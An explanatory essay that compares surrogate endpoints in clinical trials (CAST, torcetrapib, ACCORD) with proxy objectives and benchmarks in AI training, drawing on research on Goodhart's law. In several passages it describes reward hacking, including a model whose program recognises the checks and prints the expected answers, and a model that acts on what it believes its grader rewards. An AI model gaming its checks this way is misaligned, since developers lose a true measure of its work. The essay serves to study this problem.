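# What all-cause mortality endpoints in clinical trials teach about guarding AI objectives

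## Trial endpoints and their counterparts in AI

A clinical trial is an experiment that compares a treatment with an alternative in groups of patients. An endpoint is the outcome the trial measures to decide whether the treatment helps or harms patients. Some endpoints are events that patients notice, such as a stroke, and others are laboratory readings. All-cause mortality is the bluntest endpoint because it counts every death, whatever the cause. Medical researchers came to rely on it for certain questions after some drugs improved a laboratory reading, or cut deaths from one disease, without helping patients live longer.

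People who build AI systems have a similar problem. They train a system to raise one score and judge it by others, but a score is rarely what they want. Some have begun to borrow methods from clinical trials.

### One invented trial

Suppose 10,000 people have recently had a heart attack, and a company has a drug that it hopes will keep them alive. A computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups of 5,000. The treatment group takes the drug, and the control group takes a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Five years later, 400 people in the treatment group and 500 in the control group have died.

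Without the control group, 4,600 survivors out of 5,000 would make the drug look highly effective, even though most of them would have lived without it. Randomisation makes the comparison fair. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might favour fitter patients, and the groups would differ before treatment began. Random assignment tends to even out everything that affects survival, including factors nobody has thought to measure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), pairs randomisation with blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who is taking what, so that this knowledge cannot affect the care or the judging of outcomes.

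Before the trial starts, the investigators write down the primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide the trial. Here it is death from any cause within five years of randomisation. The FDA points out that "mortality" alone is too vague, because one analyst might compare the proportions alive on a fixed date and another the whole distribution of survival times. Changing the primary endpoint once the investigators know who took the drug is almost always unacceptable.

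The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) sets out the arithmetic behind that rule. A conventional statistical test has a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit in a useless drug. If a trial has ten independent endpoints and success on any one of them counts, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Investigators who choose their endpoint after seeing the data get those extra chances, and readers of the published result cannot tell that they did.

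The risk of death in the invented trial was 8% with the drug and 10% without. The relative risk is 8% divided by 10%, or 0.8, so the drug cut the risk of death by a fifth. The absolute reduction is 2 percentage points, so doctors must treat 50 people for five years to prevent one death. If the risks had been 0.8% and 1%, the relative risk would still be 0.8, but doctors would have to treat 500 people. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, argue that trial reports should always give both relative and absolute figures. One of their examples is ASCEND, a trial of aspirin in people with diabetes. Aspirin lowered serious vascular events by 1.1 percentage points and raised major bleeding by 0.9 points. Bleeding is an off-target harm, meaning one outside the problem the treatment was meant to address, and the absolute figures show that it nearly cancelled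 the benefit.

Relative risk doesn't depend on when people died during follow-up. A toy example in *Common mistakes in biostatistics* follows six smokers and six non-smokers for a year. One person in each group dies, so the relative risk is 1. But the smoker died at six months and the non-smoker at twelve, and a comparison of the groups should reflect that difference.

The hazard ratio takes into account when deaths occur. A hazard is the rate at which people die at a given moment, among those still alive at that moment, and the hazard ratio divides the treatment group's hazard by the control group's. If both hazards stay constant in the invented trial, the ratio is about 0.79, nearly the same as the relative risk because few patients died. With 40% dead in the treatment group and 50% in the control group, the relative risk would again be 0.8, but the hazard ratio would be about 0.74. Dumas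 and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, point out a subtler problem, which is that after a trial starts, a hazard compares only survivors. Frail patients whom the drug saved remain in the treatment group, while similar patients in the control group have died, so the groups gradually lose the similarity that randomization gave them.

If the drug did nothing, the probability of a gap of at least 100 deaths would be about 1 in 2,000. This probability, called the p-value, is far below the usual threshold of 1 in 20.

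The opposite mistake is to miss an effect that exists. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. With 10,000 patients and a true fall in risk from 10% to 8%, the power is about 94%. With 1,000 patients it is about 20%, so about four in five such trials would fail to show that a useful drug works. A trial planned for 80% power, a common choice, needs about 6,400 patients. If the true fall were only from 10% to 9%, it would need about 27,000.

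Two trials of oral semaglutide, a diabetes drug, show that a larger trial can provide much stronger evidence even when it finds a smaller effect. Both counted cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes together, and Zaitoon and colleagues tabulate the results. PIONEER-6 had 3,183 patients and 137 of these events. Its hazard ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.57 to 1.11. That range includes 1, which means no effect, so PIONEER-6 left open whether the drug prevented any of these events. SOUL followed 9,650 patients for about three times as long and recorded 1,247 events. Its hazard ratio was 0.86, a smaller effect, but its interval ran from 0.77 to 0.96 and so excluded 1.

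Low power matters most for harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to an international standard for reporting trials, warns that randomised trials usually have too few patients and too little follow-up to estimate harms adequately. A trial that finds no significant increase in deaths may have been too small to detect an increase. The FDA notes that when deaths are too rare to serve as the primary endpoint, investigators generally make a more frequent outcome primary and death secondary.

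The company could run a cheaper trial by using a surrogate endpoint, a measure that substitutes for a clinical outcome and is expected to predict it. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health, defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". If the company settled for showing that its drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15, it would need about 280 patients for 80% power and might have an answer in months. The incentive to use surrogates is even stronger for treatments meant to prevent disease in healthy people. Experts at a 2025 Duke Clinical Research Institute meeting, summarised in the institute's *From Survival to Significance*, judged that trials of such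 treatments on traditional endpoints could need decades of follow-up and are often not feasible.

Using surrogate outcomes brings savings, but it can be dangerous. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) describes the CAST trial, in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats tripled the death rate.

### Rewards, benchmarks and evaluations

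A large language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set these by training the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then usually train it further to increase a reward, a number that scores its output.

In a typical round of that training, the model receives a task, such as a programming problem, and writes several attempts. Each attempt gets a reward from a scorer, which may be a program that runs the code against a set of checks or a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The process repeats with new tasks for a very large number of attempts.

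If the model writes four programs and two pass the checks, those two earn 1 and the others earn 0. The passing programs scored above the average of 0.5, so the algorithm makes programs like them more likely. It reinforces a program that solves the problem as much as one that recognises the checks and prints the expected answers. This is how reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, can develop.

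In symbols, training searches for parameters θ that make

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

as large as possible. Here x is a task, y is an attempt by the model with parameters θ, r is the reward, and E means the average over tasks and attempts. J is the objective, the quantity the system is trained to increase. Real training runs add other terms, such as a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, but the designers' wishes about the task come in only through r. Where r stands in for something that the designers care about and cannot write down, as it nearly always does, the objective is a proxy objective.

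An evaluation is a test that developers use to judge a system, separate from the signal that trained it. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Developers can run a benchmark in an afternoon without involving users, but like the company with its blood pressure readings, they have to ask whether the quick measure predicts the outcome that matters.

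Benchmark scores are sometimes a poor guide to how well a model works in use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks with surrogate endpoints, using a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) as its main example. Given a complete written description of a patient, the language models in that trial named the right condition 95% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models in conversation named it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. The models date from 2024, so these levels are out of date, but the size of the gap is still of interest. Raman and colleagues estimate that about 31 of the 61 percentage points lost came from the way patients phrase questions and from the back-and-forth of conversation, both of which a better benchmark could include. The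 other 30 came from what people did with the answers, which no benchmark made only of conversations can measure. This split rests on one trial, and they offer it as an illustration.

### The correspondence

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), written from the streaming company Spotify, explicitly compares each change to an AI product to a clinical trial. The surrogate is the evaluation that developers run beforehand. The endpoint is what happens to users in an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The right-hand column below uses the paper's running example, a system that answers customer support requests.

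| In a clinical trial | In AI | Example: a support system |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to the system | A revised prompt or a new model |
| Patient | A user or a task | A customer with a request |
| Control group | Users or tasks that get the unchanged system | Customers who get the old version |
| Surrogate endpoint | Proxy objective or benchmark | A judge's score for sampled replies |
| Clinical outcome | What the user needed | Problem solved, with no hand-off to a human and no repeat contact within seven days |
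| Death from any cause | No obvious counterpart | None |

The surrogate endpoint has two counterparts in AI, the benchmark score and the training reward. These may be the same number, computed by the same program, but developers use them differently. The last row of the table has no counterpart in AI. A count of all deaths includes those from liver poisoning and those from cardiac arrest, but AI has no single event that reflects every kind of harm.

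### Tests and targets

People can use a measure to test a finished product, or as a target that shapes the product while it is being made. The 900 deaths in the invented trial were used to test the drug and never changed its molecule. A training reward is a target, since it changes the model at every step. A drug would go through something similar if a chemist adjusted the molecule after each patient's blood pressure reading, kept whatever changes lowered the reading, and repeated this for a million patients without looking at anything else.

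A flawed measure used as a test can lead to a wrong verdict on a drug without changing the drug, but one used as a target can build its flaw into the system being optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) report his law as saying that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once people rely on it to control what happens. They add that the effect's importance depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure, which is why they single out AI.

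The two uses overlap somewhat. Doctors raise a patient's dose until the blood pressure falls into range, and companies pick compounds for development by their laboratory readings, so in both cases the measure is a target. An AI evaluation can also become a target without anybody training on it. Suppose developers make 100 equally good versions of a system and release the one that scores best on a benchmark where chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner will typically score about 2.5 points above the average purely by luck. This is the same problem as with the ten endpoints, and developers can use nearly the same remedy, which is to decide in advance what will count and then test the chosen version once on fresh tasks.

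Trials mostly use endpoints to test treatments that were fixed beforehand, whereas AI training uses measures as targets. Randomisation, blinding and a primary endpoint chosen in advance all guard against misjudging a fixed treatment. AI evaluations need the same protection, at least while they are used only as tests. It is much less clear how any of these rules could protect a training objective, because the system changes in response to it. The question is therefore which of medicine's protections for endpoints also work for AI, and why.

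## Surrogate endpoints and how they hid harmful drugs

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning against trusting a surrogate endpoint. DeMets and colleagues report that doctors were already giving the kind of drugs it tested to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, because the drugs suppressed an irregular heartbeat that predicts sudden death.

### Suppressing extra heartbeats

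A heart attack leaves a scar, and the lower chambers of a scarred heart often produce extra, early beats. Many patients hardly notice them, but survivors who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly, when a chaotic rhythm stops the heart from pumping. Doctors reasoned that the extra beats might set off the fatal rhythm, so a drug that removed them ought to prevent deaths. The CAST *Preliminary report* (1989) says that nobody knew whether it did.

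CAST compared the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine with placebo. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. The primary endpoint was death from arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm), and death from any cause was a secondary endpoint.

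Before randomising anyone, the investigators held a run-in in which patients tried the drugs while wearing the monitor. Patients went on to the main trial only if a drug suppressed their extra beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75%) had gone on to randomisation. So everyone who took an active drug in the main trial had already responded to it, as measured by the surrogate. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

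DeMets notes in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that the monitoring plan had a formal statistical threshold for benefit but only an advisory one for harm. The encainide and flecainide part of the trial ended because of harm, after a mean follow-up of 10 months. The final death counts were as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
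| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Any cause | 63 | 26 |

The risk of death was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, a relative risk of 2.4, so the common claim that the drugs tripled the death rate is a slight exaggeration. The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them for ten months.

A cause-specific endpoint, arrhythmic death, also showed the harm, with a relative risk of 2.6, so all-cause mortality was not needed to expose it. Counting only arrhythmic deaths would have missed 10 of the 37 extra deaths, and most of those 10 followed a new heart attack in which the circulation collapsed. The surrogate had hidden the danger because doctors who judged the drugs by the monitor had no reason to compare arrhythmic deaths in the two groups.

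They would have seen few other clues in ordinary practice. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were equally common in the two groups. The deaths also looked like deaths from the disease, since heart attack survivors can die of arrhythmia without taking any drug, as 16 people on placebo did. A typical surrogate trial would not have helped either. With 50 patients in each group for ten months, we would expect about four deaths on the drugs and two on placebo, a difference that often occurs by chance.

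### Torcetrapib and cholesterol

The blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. People with a lot of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with a lot of high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol have fewer. Statins lower LDL, but NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, notes that low HDL remains a risk factor even after a statin has lowered a patient's LDL. Raising HDL therefore looked like the obvious next step. Torcetrapib raises it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles.

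Torcetrapib's manufacturer sponsored ILLUMINATE, a blinded trial in 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%, so the drug improved both surrogates.

The investigators had planned an average follow-up of 4.5 years but stopped after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The hazard ratio was 1.25 (95% CI 1.09 to 1.44) for the primary endpoint, a first major cardiovascular event, and 1.58 (95% CI 1.14 to 2.19) for death from any cause.

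The cause of the extra deaths is still uncertain. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points, which seemed a likely cause. But *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that patients with larger rises died less often than those with smaller ones, and that some of the extra deaths had causes outside the heart and blood vessels. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium, and patients whose potassium fell most were more likely to die. These comparisons are weak evidence because nobody randomised patients to a large or small change in blood pressure or potassium. The investigators saw signs of an effect unrelated to CETP, but could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

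### ACCORD and blood sugar

The ACCORD trial tested a treatment target rather than a drug. Doctors monitor diabetes with glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. In observational studies, each additional percentage point was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD Study Group, 2008) examined whether lowering glycated haemoglobin to normal would reduce those risks.

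The trial randomised 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high cardiovascular risk. Their median reading at the start was 8.1%. Doctors aimed for less than 6.0% in the intensive group and 7.0 to 7.9% in the standard group. They could use any approved drugs in any combination, and they changed the drugs or doses an average of 4.4 times a year in the intensive group and 2.0 times in the standard group. Within a year the median readings were 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

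If the observational association had been causal, the 1.1-point gap between the groups would have meant about 12 or 13% fewer deaths with intensive treatment. Instead, 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22. The trial's independent monitoring committee recommended ending the intensive regimen after a mean of 3.5 years, when there had been one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively.

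The evidence here is weaker than in CAST. The confidence interval for deaths ran from 1.01 to 1.46, so it barely excluded no effect, and trials stopped early because of a bad trend tend to exaggerate that trend. Non-fatal heart attacks also fell by about a quarter under the intensive regimen. The primary endpoint, which combined these with non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, slightly favoured the regimen, with 352 events against 371, even though cardiovascular deaths rose.

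The investigators found no clear explanation for the excess deaths. Episodes of low blood sugar requiring medical help were three times as common in the intensive group, but the reviewers who classified the deaths judged only one in each group to be probably related to low blood sugar. A later analysis, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, found the excess risk in only some of the intensively treated patients. Other possible explanations include the speed of the fall in blood sugar, weight gain, and unknown interactions between drugs at high doses.

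### Four routes to failure

In all three cases the surrogate predicted the outcome in untreated patients. *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes four ways such a measure can still mislead. Thomas Fleming later went through them with examples in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

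A surrogate can accompany a disease without helping to cause the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Giving them interleukin-2 to raise the count does not reduce transmission, Fleming said, because a low count does not cause it. HDL cholesterol may be another such surrogate. NewAmsterdam Pharma's *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) cites genetic studies and reanalyses of trials as evidence that low CETP activity protects people by lowering LDL, not by raising HDL. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it is developing obicetrapib, a CETP blocker that lowers LDL by 35 to 40%. A trial of the drug's effect on cardiovascular events in almost 10,000 people was due to finish in late 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early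 sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes*.

A disease may also harm patients along several pathways, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The benefit is then smaller than the surrogate suggests. Fleming imagined an established drug that lowers LDL and also improves other blood fats. A new drug that matched it only on LDL would look just as good in a trial that measured nothing else.

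A surrogate can also hide a drug's benefit when the drug works through a pathway that the surrogate doesn't reflect. Children with chronic granulomatous disease suffer serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers testing gamma-interferon considered using bacterial killing as the endpoint, partly to spare half the children placebo injections three times a week, but they counted infections instead. The drug reduced infections by 70% with no measurable effect on bacterial killing, so a trial that relied on the surrogate would have rejected an effective treatment.

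Finally, a treatment can affect the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the surrogate or the disease. Fleming calls these effects off-target and includes both CAST and torcetrapib as examples. Most of the extra deaths in CAST came from arrhythmia, the problem the drugs were meant to treat, but the effect was still off-target in Fleming's sense because it bypassed the surrogate.

His assignment is sound for CAST, although the mechanism was still unknown when the trial reported. A bystander surrogate, or a blocked pathway that matters less than expected, can explain why a drug fails to help, but not why people who take it die more often than people on placebo. Extra beats may well have been a bystander too, but the excess deaths must have had another cause. The case of torcetrapib is similar but less settled, because blocking CETP could itself be harmful.

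ACCORD can't be confidently assigned to any of the four diagrams. If the drugs interacted badly, the harm bypassed the surrogate. If the low blood sugar did the damage, the surrogate was on the causal pathway, and the mistake was to assume that lower is always better. None of the diagrams shows the second case, but Fleming raised it separately, observing that when a treatment moves a surrogate a long way, "more isn't always better".

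One of Fleming's examples was a trial comparing standard and high doses of a drug that raises haematocrit, the proportion of blood made up of red cells, in patients with kidney failure. Within each group, patients whose haematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised average haematocrit by nearly 10 points, so it should have cut deaths by at least a quarter. Instead, deaths rose by 30%, which Fleming attributed partly to blood clots.

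### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A large enough off-target harm will produce the paradox, but it can also occur with a drug that has no off-target effects, as an invented example shows.

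Suppose a surrogate is either on or off, and the drug affects survival only by switching it. In 70% of patients, the drug switches the surrogate on, but half of them survive whether it is on or off. In the other 30%, the drug switches the surrogate off, and these patients survive only if it is on.

| Patients | Surrogate without drug | Surrogate with drug | Survival without drug | Survival with drug |
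|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the total | Off | On | 50% | 50% |
| 30% of the total | On | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone | On in 30% | On in 70% | 65% | 35% |

Survival is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65% without the drug, and 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 0% = 35% with it. The drug more than doubles the share of patients with a good surrogate reading but nearly halves the share who survive.

All the usual reasons to trust a surrogate hold here. Among patients who don't take the drug, everyone with the surrogate on survives, compared with half of those with it off. Among patients who take the drug, half of those with the surrogate on survive, and none of those with it off do. The link is also causal, since switching the surrogate on in everybody would give 65% survival and switching it off in everybody would give 35%.

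The error comes from multiplying averages. For each patient, let *a* be +1 if the drug turns the surrogate on and −1 if it turns it off, and let *b* be how much having the surrogate on raises the chance of survival. The drug changes that patient's chance of survival by *a* × *b*. The average of *a* is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the average of *b* is 0.3, since it is 1 for three patients in ten and 0 for the rest. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted rise in survival of 12 percentage points. But the average of the products is 0.7 × (1 × 0) + 0.3 × (−1 × 1) = −0.3, a fall of 30 points. The two calculations agree only if *a* and *b* are uncorrelated across patients, and here the drug turns the surrogate off in exactly the patients who depend on it.

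Real drugs are unlikely to have effects as extreme as those in the invented example, but an average improvement in a surrogate can hide a worsening in some patients. CAST's run-in removed most such patients before the trial began, because it kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Unless the suppression later wore off, this version of the paradox is a poor explanation for the deaths in CAST, which makes an off-target effect more likely. The surrogate in the invented example would fail a formal criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, but applying the criterion requires the survival data that a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary.

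### Why medicine still uses surrogates

Between 2010 and 2012, 45% of new drugs approved in the United States were approved on the basis of a surrogate, according to an article quoted by Gelman (2018). The main reasons are speed and cost. *Surrogate End Points, Health Outcomes, and the Drug-Approval Process* (Psaty, Weiss and colleagues, 1999) reports that a trial that measures cholesterol typically needs about 100 patients for 3 to 12 months, while one that counts cardiovascular events often needs several thousand for four or five years.

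Waiting also leads to avoidable deaths when a drug works. Suppose a million people could benefit from a drug that, like the invented one in the previous section, prevents one death for every 50 patients over five years. Each year of delay would then mean roughly 4,000 avoidable deaths. Statins are a real example of drugs whose benefit a surrogate correctly predicted. Regulators first approved them because they lowered cholesterol in small, short studies, and large trials later confirmed that they prevent heart attacks and strokes.

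HIV is another success, though finding a good surrogate took more than one attempt. Soon after CAST, when researchers were debating how to test AIDS drugs, Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, said that no marker yet correlated with survival (*SURROGATE ENDPOINTS FOR AIDS DRUGS*, the Pink Sheet). The best candidate was the CD4 count, but DeMets's *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* lists it among the failures because treatment raised the count without affecting progression to AIDS. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has done better, plausibly because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. Fleming judged that keeping the virus undetectable for a year was probably a reliable surrogate for preventing AIDS and death in patients with very low CD4 counts. He thought the question was much more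 complicated for newly infected people, who would have to be followed for much longer.

Psaty and colleagues describe the reasoning behind approval on a surrogate as an argument by analogy: drug A improves the surrogate and prevents disease in large trials, drug B improves the surrogate in a short trial, and therefore drug B will prevent disease too. The argument is strongest when the drugs are alike, so it is weakest for a new kind of drug, where a quick answer would be most useful. Statin trials had shown that lowering LDL could go with longer life, but the older drug clofibrate had lowered cholesterol and raised total deaths, and torcetrapib worked by a different mechanism from either.

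DeMets and colleagues count blood pressure among the few surrogates that researchers have properly validated, in this case for drugs that treat high blood pressure. Yet in an analysis that Psaty and colleagues cite, low and high doses of diuretics, which make the body shed salt and water, both lowered blood pressure, but low doses reduced coronary heart disease by 28% and high doses by only 1%.

Psaty and colleagues propose a compromise for drugs that treat cardiovascular risk factors. Regulators could keep approving these drugs based on surrogate endpoints but require a large trial afterwards that runs three to five years and counts major disease events. Patients would get good drugs sooner, and the trials would expose bad ones within a few years. Psaty and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to join a trial and risk getting the placebo once their doctor can prescribe the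 drug.

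## Proxy objectives in AI and what optimisation does to them

AI developers train on proxies because the outcome they care about is slow and expensive to measure, which is also why regulators accept surrogates. A company can't wait a week to learn whether each of a million sampled replies solved a customer's problem, so it trains on a judge's score. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, adjusts a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible outputs.

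### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a step up on the proxy could ever be a step down in what the designers want. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns by each standard. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

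Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner prefers the reverse. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy safe, because it then scores some outcomes equally when the owner prefers one, but never reverses the owner's preference.

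The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine days in ten. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, but their true values to the owner are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This stricter result is the relevant one for language models, because they sample their outputs at random according to their probabilities.

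Nearly every useful proxy is hackable by this standard, much as one can imagine, for almost any surrogate, a drug that improves it but shortens life. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. It covers every possible harmful step, including those that training would never take.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead bases its definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. A designer usually pictures some ordinary range of behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the goal within it. The definition represents this range with a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. A proxy is a measure that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a policy that earns less true reward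 than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers as one of their test settings. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. But a policy might raise the average by holding up a few cars while the rest drive fast. When the researchers trained a policy on average speed, the correlation broke down and total commuting time was longer than under the base policy.

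CAST fits this definition well. Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients, who correspond to the base policy, and patients on the drugs did worse than patients on placebo.

The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the trained policy close to the base policy. Developers usually do this by penalising drift from the starting model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Their penalty compares the situations the two policies reach as well as the choices they make, because a small change in steering can take a car somewhere the base policy never went. It gave better true reward than the usual penalty in all their test environments, which included driving, pandemic control and blood sugar regulation. The method is hard to apply in practice because designers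 need to know how well the proxy correlates with a true reward they often can't measure.

### What happens to things the objective leaves out

A cause-specific endpoint can accurately count what it covers and still mislead, because it omits other deaths. The closest formal parallel in AI is the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In this model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources prevent anyone from raising all of them indefinitely. The designers write an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and an optimiser then changes the world step by step to raise that objective as far as possible.

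They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

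Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. If the optimiser raises the two attributes in the objective equally and takes equally from the other two, the system passes through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
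| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the system had too little revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, further optimisation lowers utility, which falls by 1.86 points while the proxy score gains its last 0.14 points. The proxy score rises steadily throughout, so somebody watching only that score would miss the decline.

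The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where omitted attributes can get much worse. For any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy to the limit will take utility below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers include and whatever algorithm they use.

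The theorem depends on a condition called compactness. Roughly, any change to the world must become either impossible or bad if taken far enough. This usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of revenue adds less value or uses up more resources, until the trade is no longer worthwhile. The model also assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others, which excludes cases where neglect damages the proxy itself, as when unhappy users stop watching and revenue falls. The guarantee applies only to optimisation that continues to the end, and a developer who stopped midway through the example would have done very well.

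In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimiser damages the omitted attributes because doing so raises its score. This is an important difference from a cause-specific endpoint. If a drug that prevents arrhythmia also causes cancer, the cancer is a separate effect of its chemistry and doesn't make the drug better at preventing arrhythmia.

They analyse two remedies. The first is for the optimiser to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. If it can, a suitably designed proxy rises only when utility rises, but this requires protecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement over short steps, provided the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up.

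Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot tell in advance at what point optimisation becomes harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far anyone optimises it. The premise is plausible, since the proxy column in the table doesn't show where true utility starts to decline. But the conclusion follows only if developers also can't detect the decline as it happens. Measuring true utility periodically, as a trial's monitoring committee counts deaths, would have revealed the decline soon after the midpoint.

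### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy stops tracking a goal when it is optimised. Most of the examples below come from earlier sections.

| Variant | Why the link fails | What it requires | Medical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect luck | Choosing among candidates | Picking one compound from many by a laboratory reading | Releasing the best of 100 versions on a benchmark |
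| Extremal | The relationship changes at unusual values | Selection strong enough to reach those values | A high dose that raised haematocrit and deaths | Nonsense text that a reward model scores highly |
| Causal | Somebody changes the measure without changing the goal | An intervention | Interleukin-2 raising CD4 counts | A program that prints the expected answers |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the measure | An agent with its own goals | None for the drug itself | A model that acts on what it believes its grader rewards |

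Regressional failure is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but it is the mildest kind of failure. If true quality and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a system that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting for high scores still helps, but the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score.

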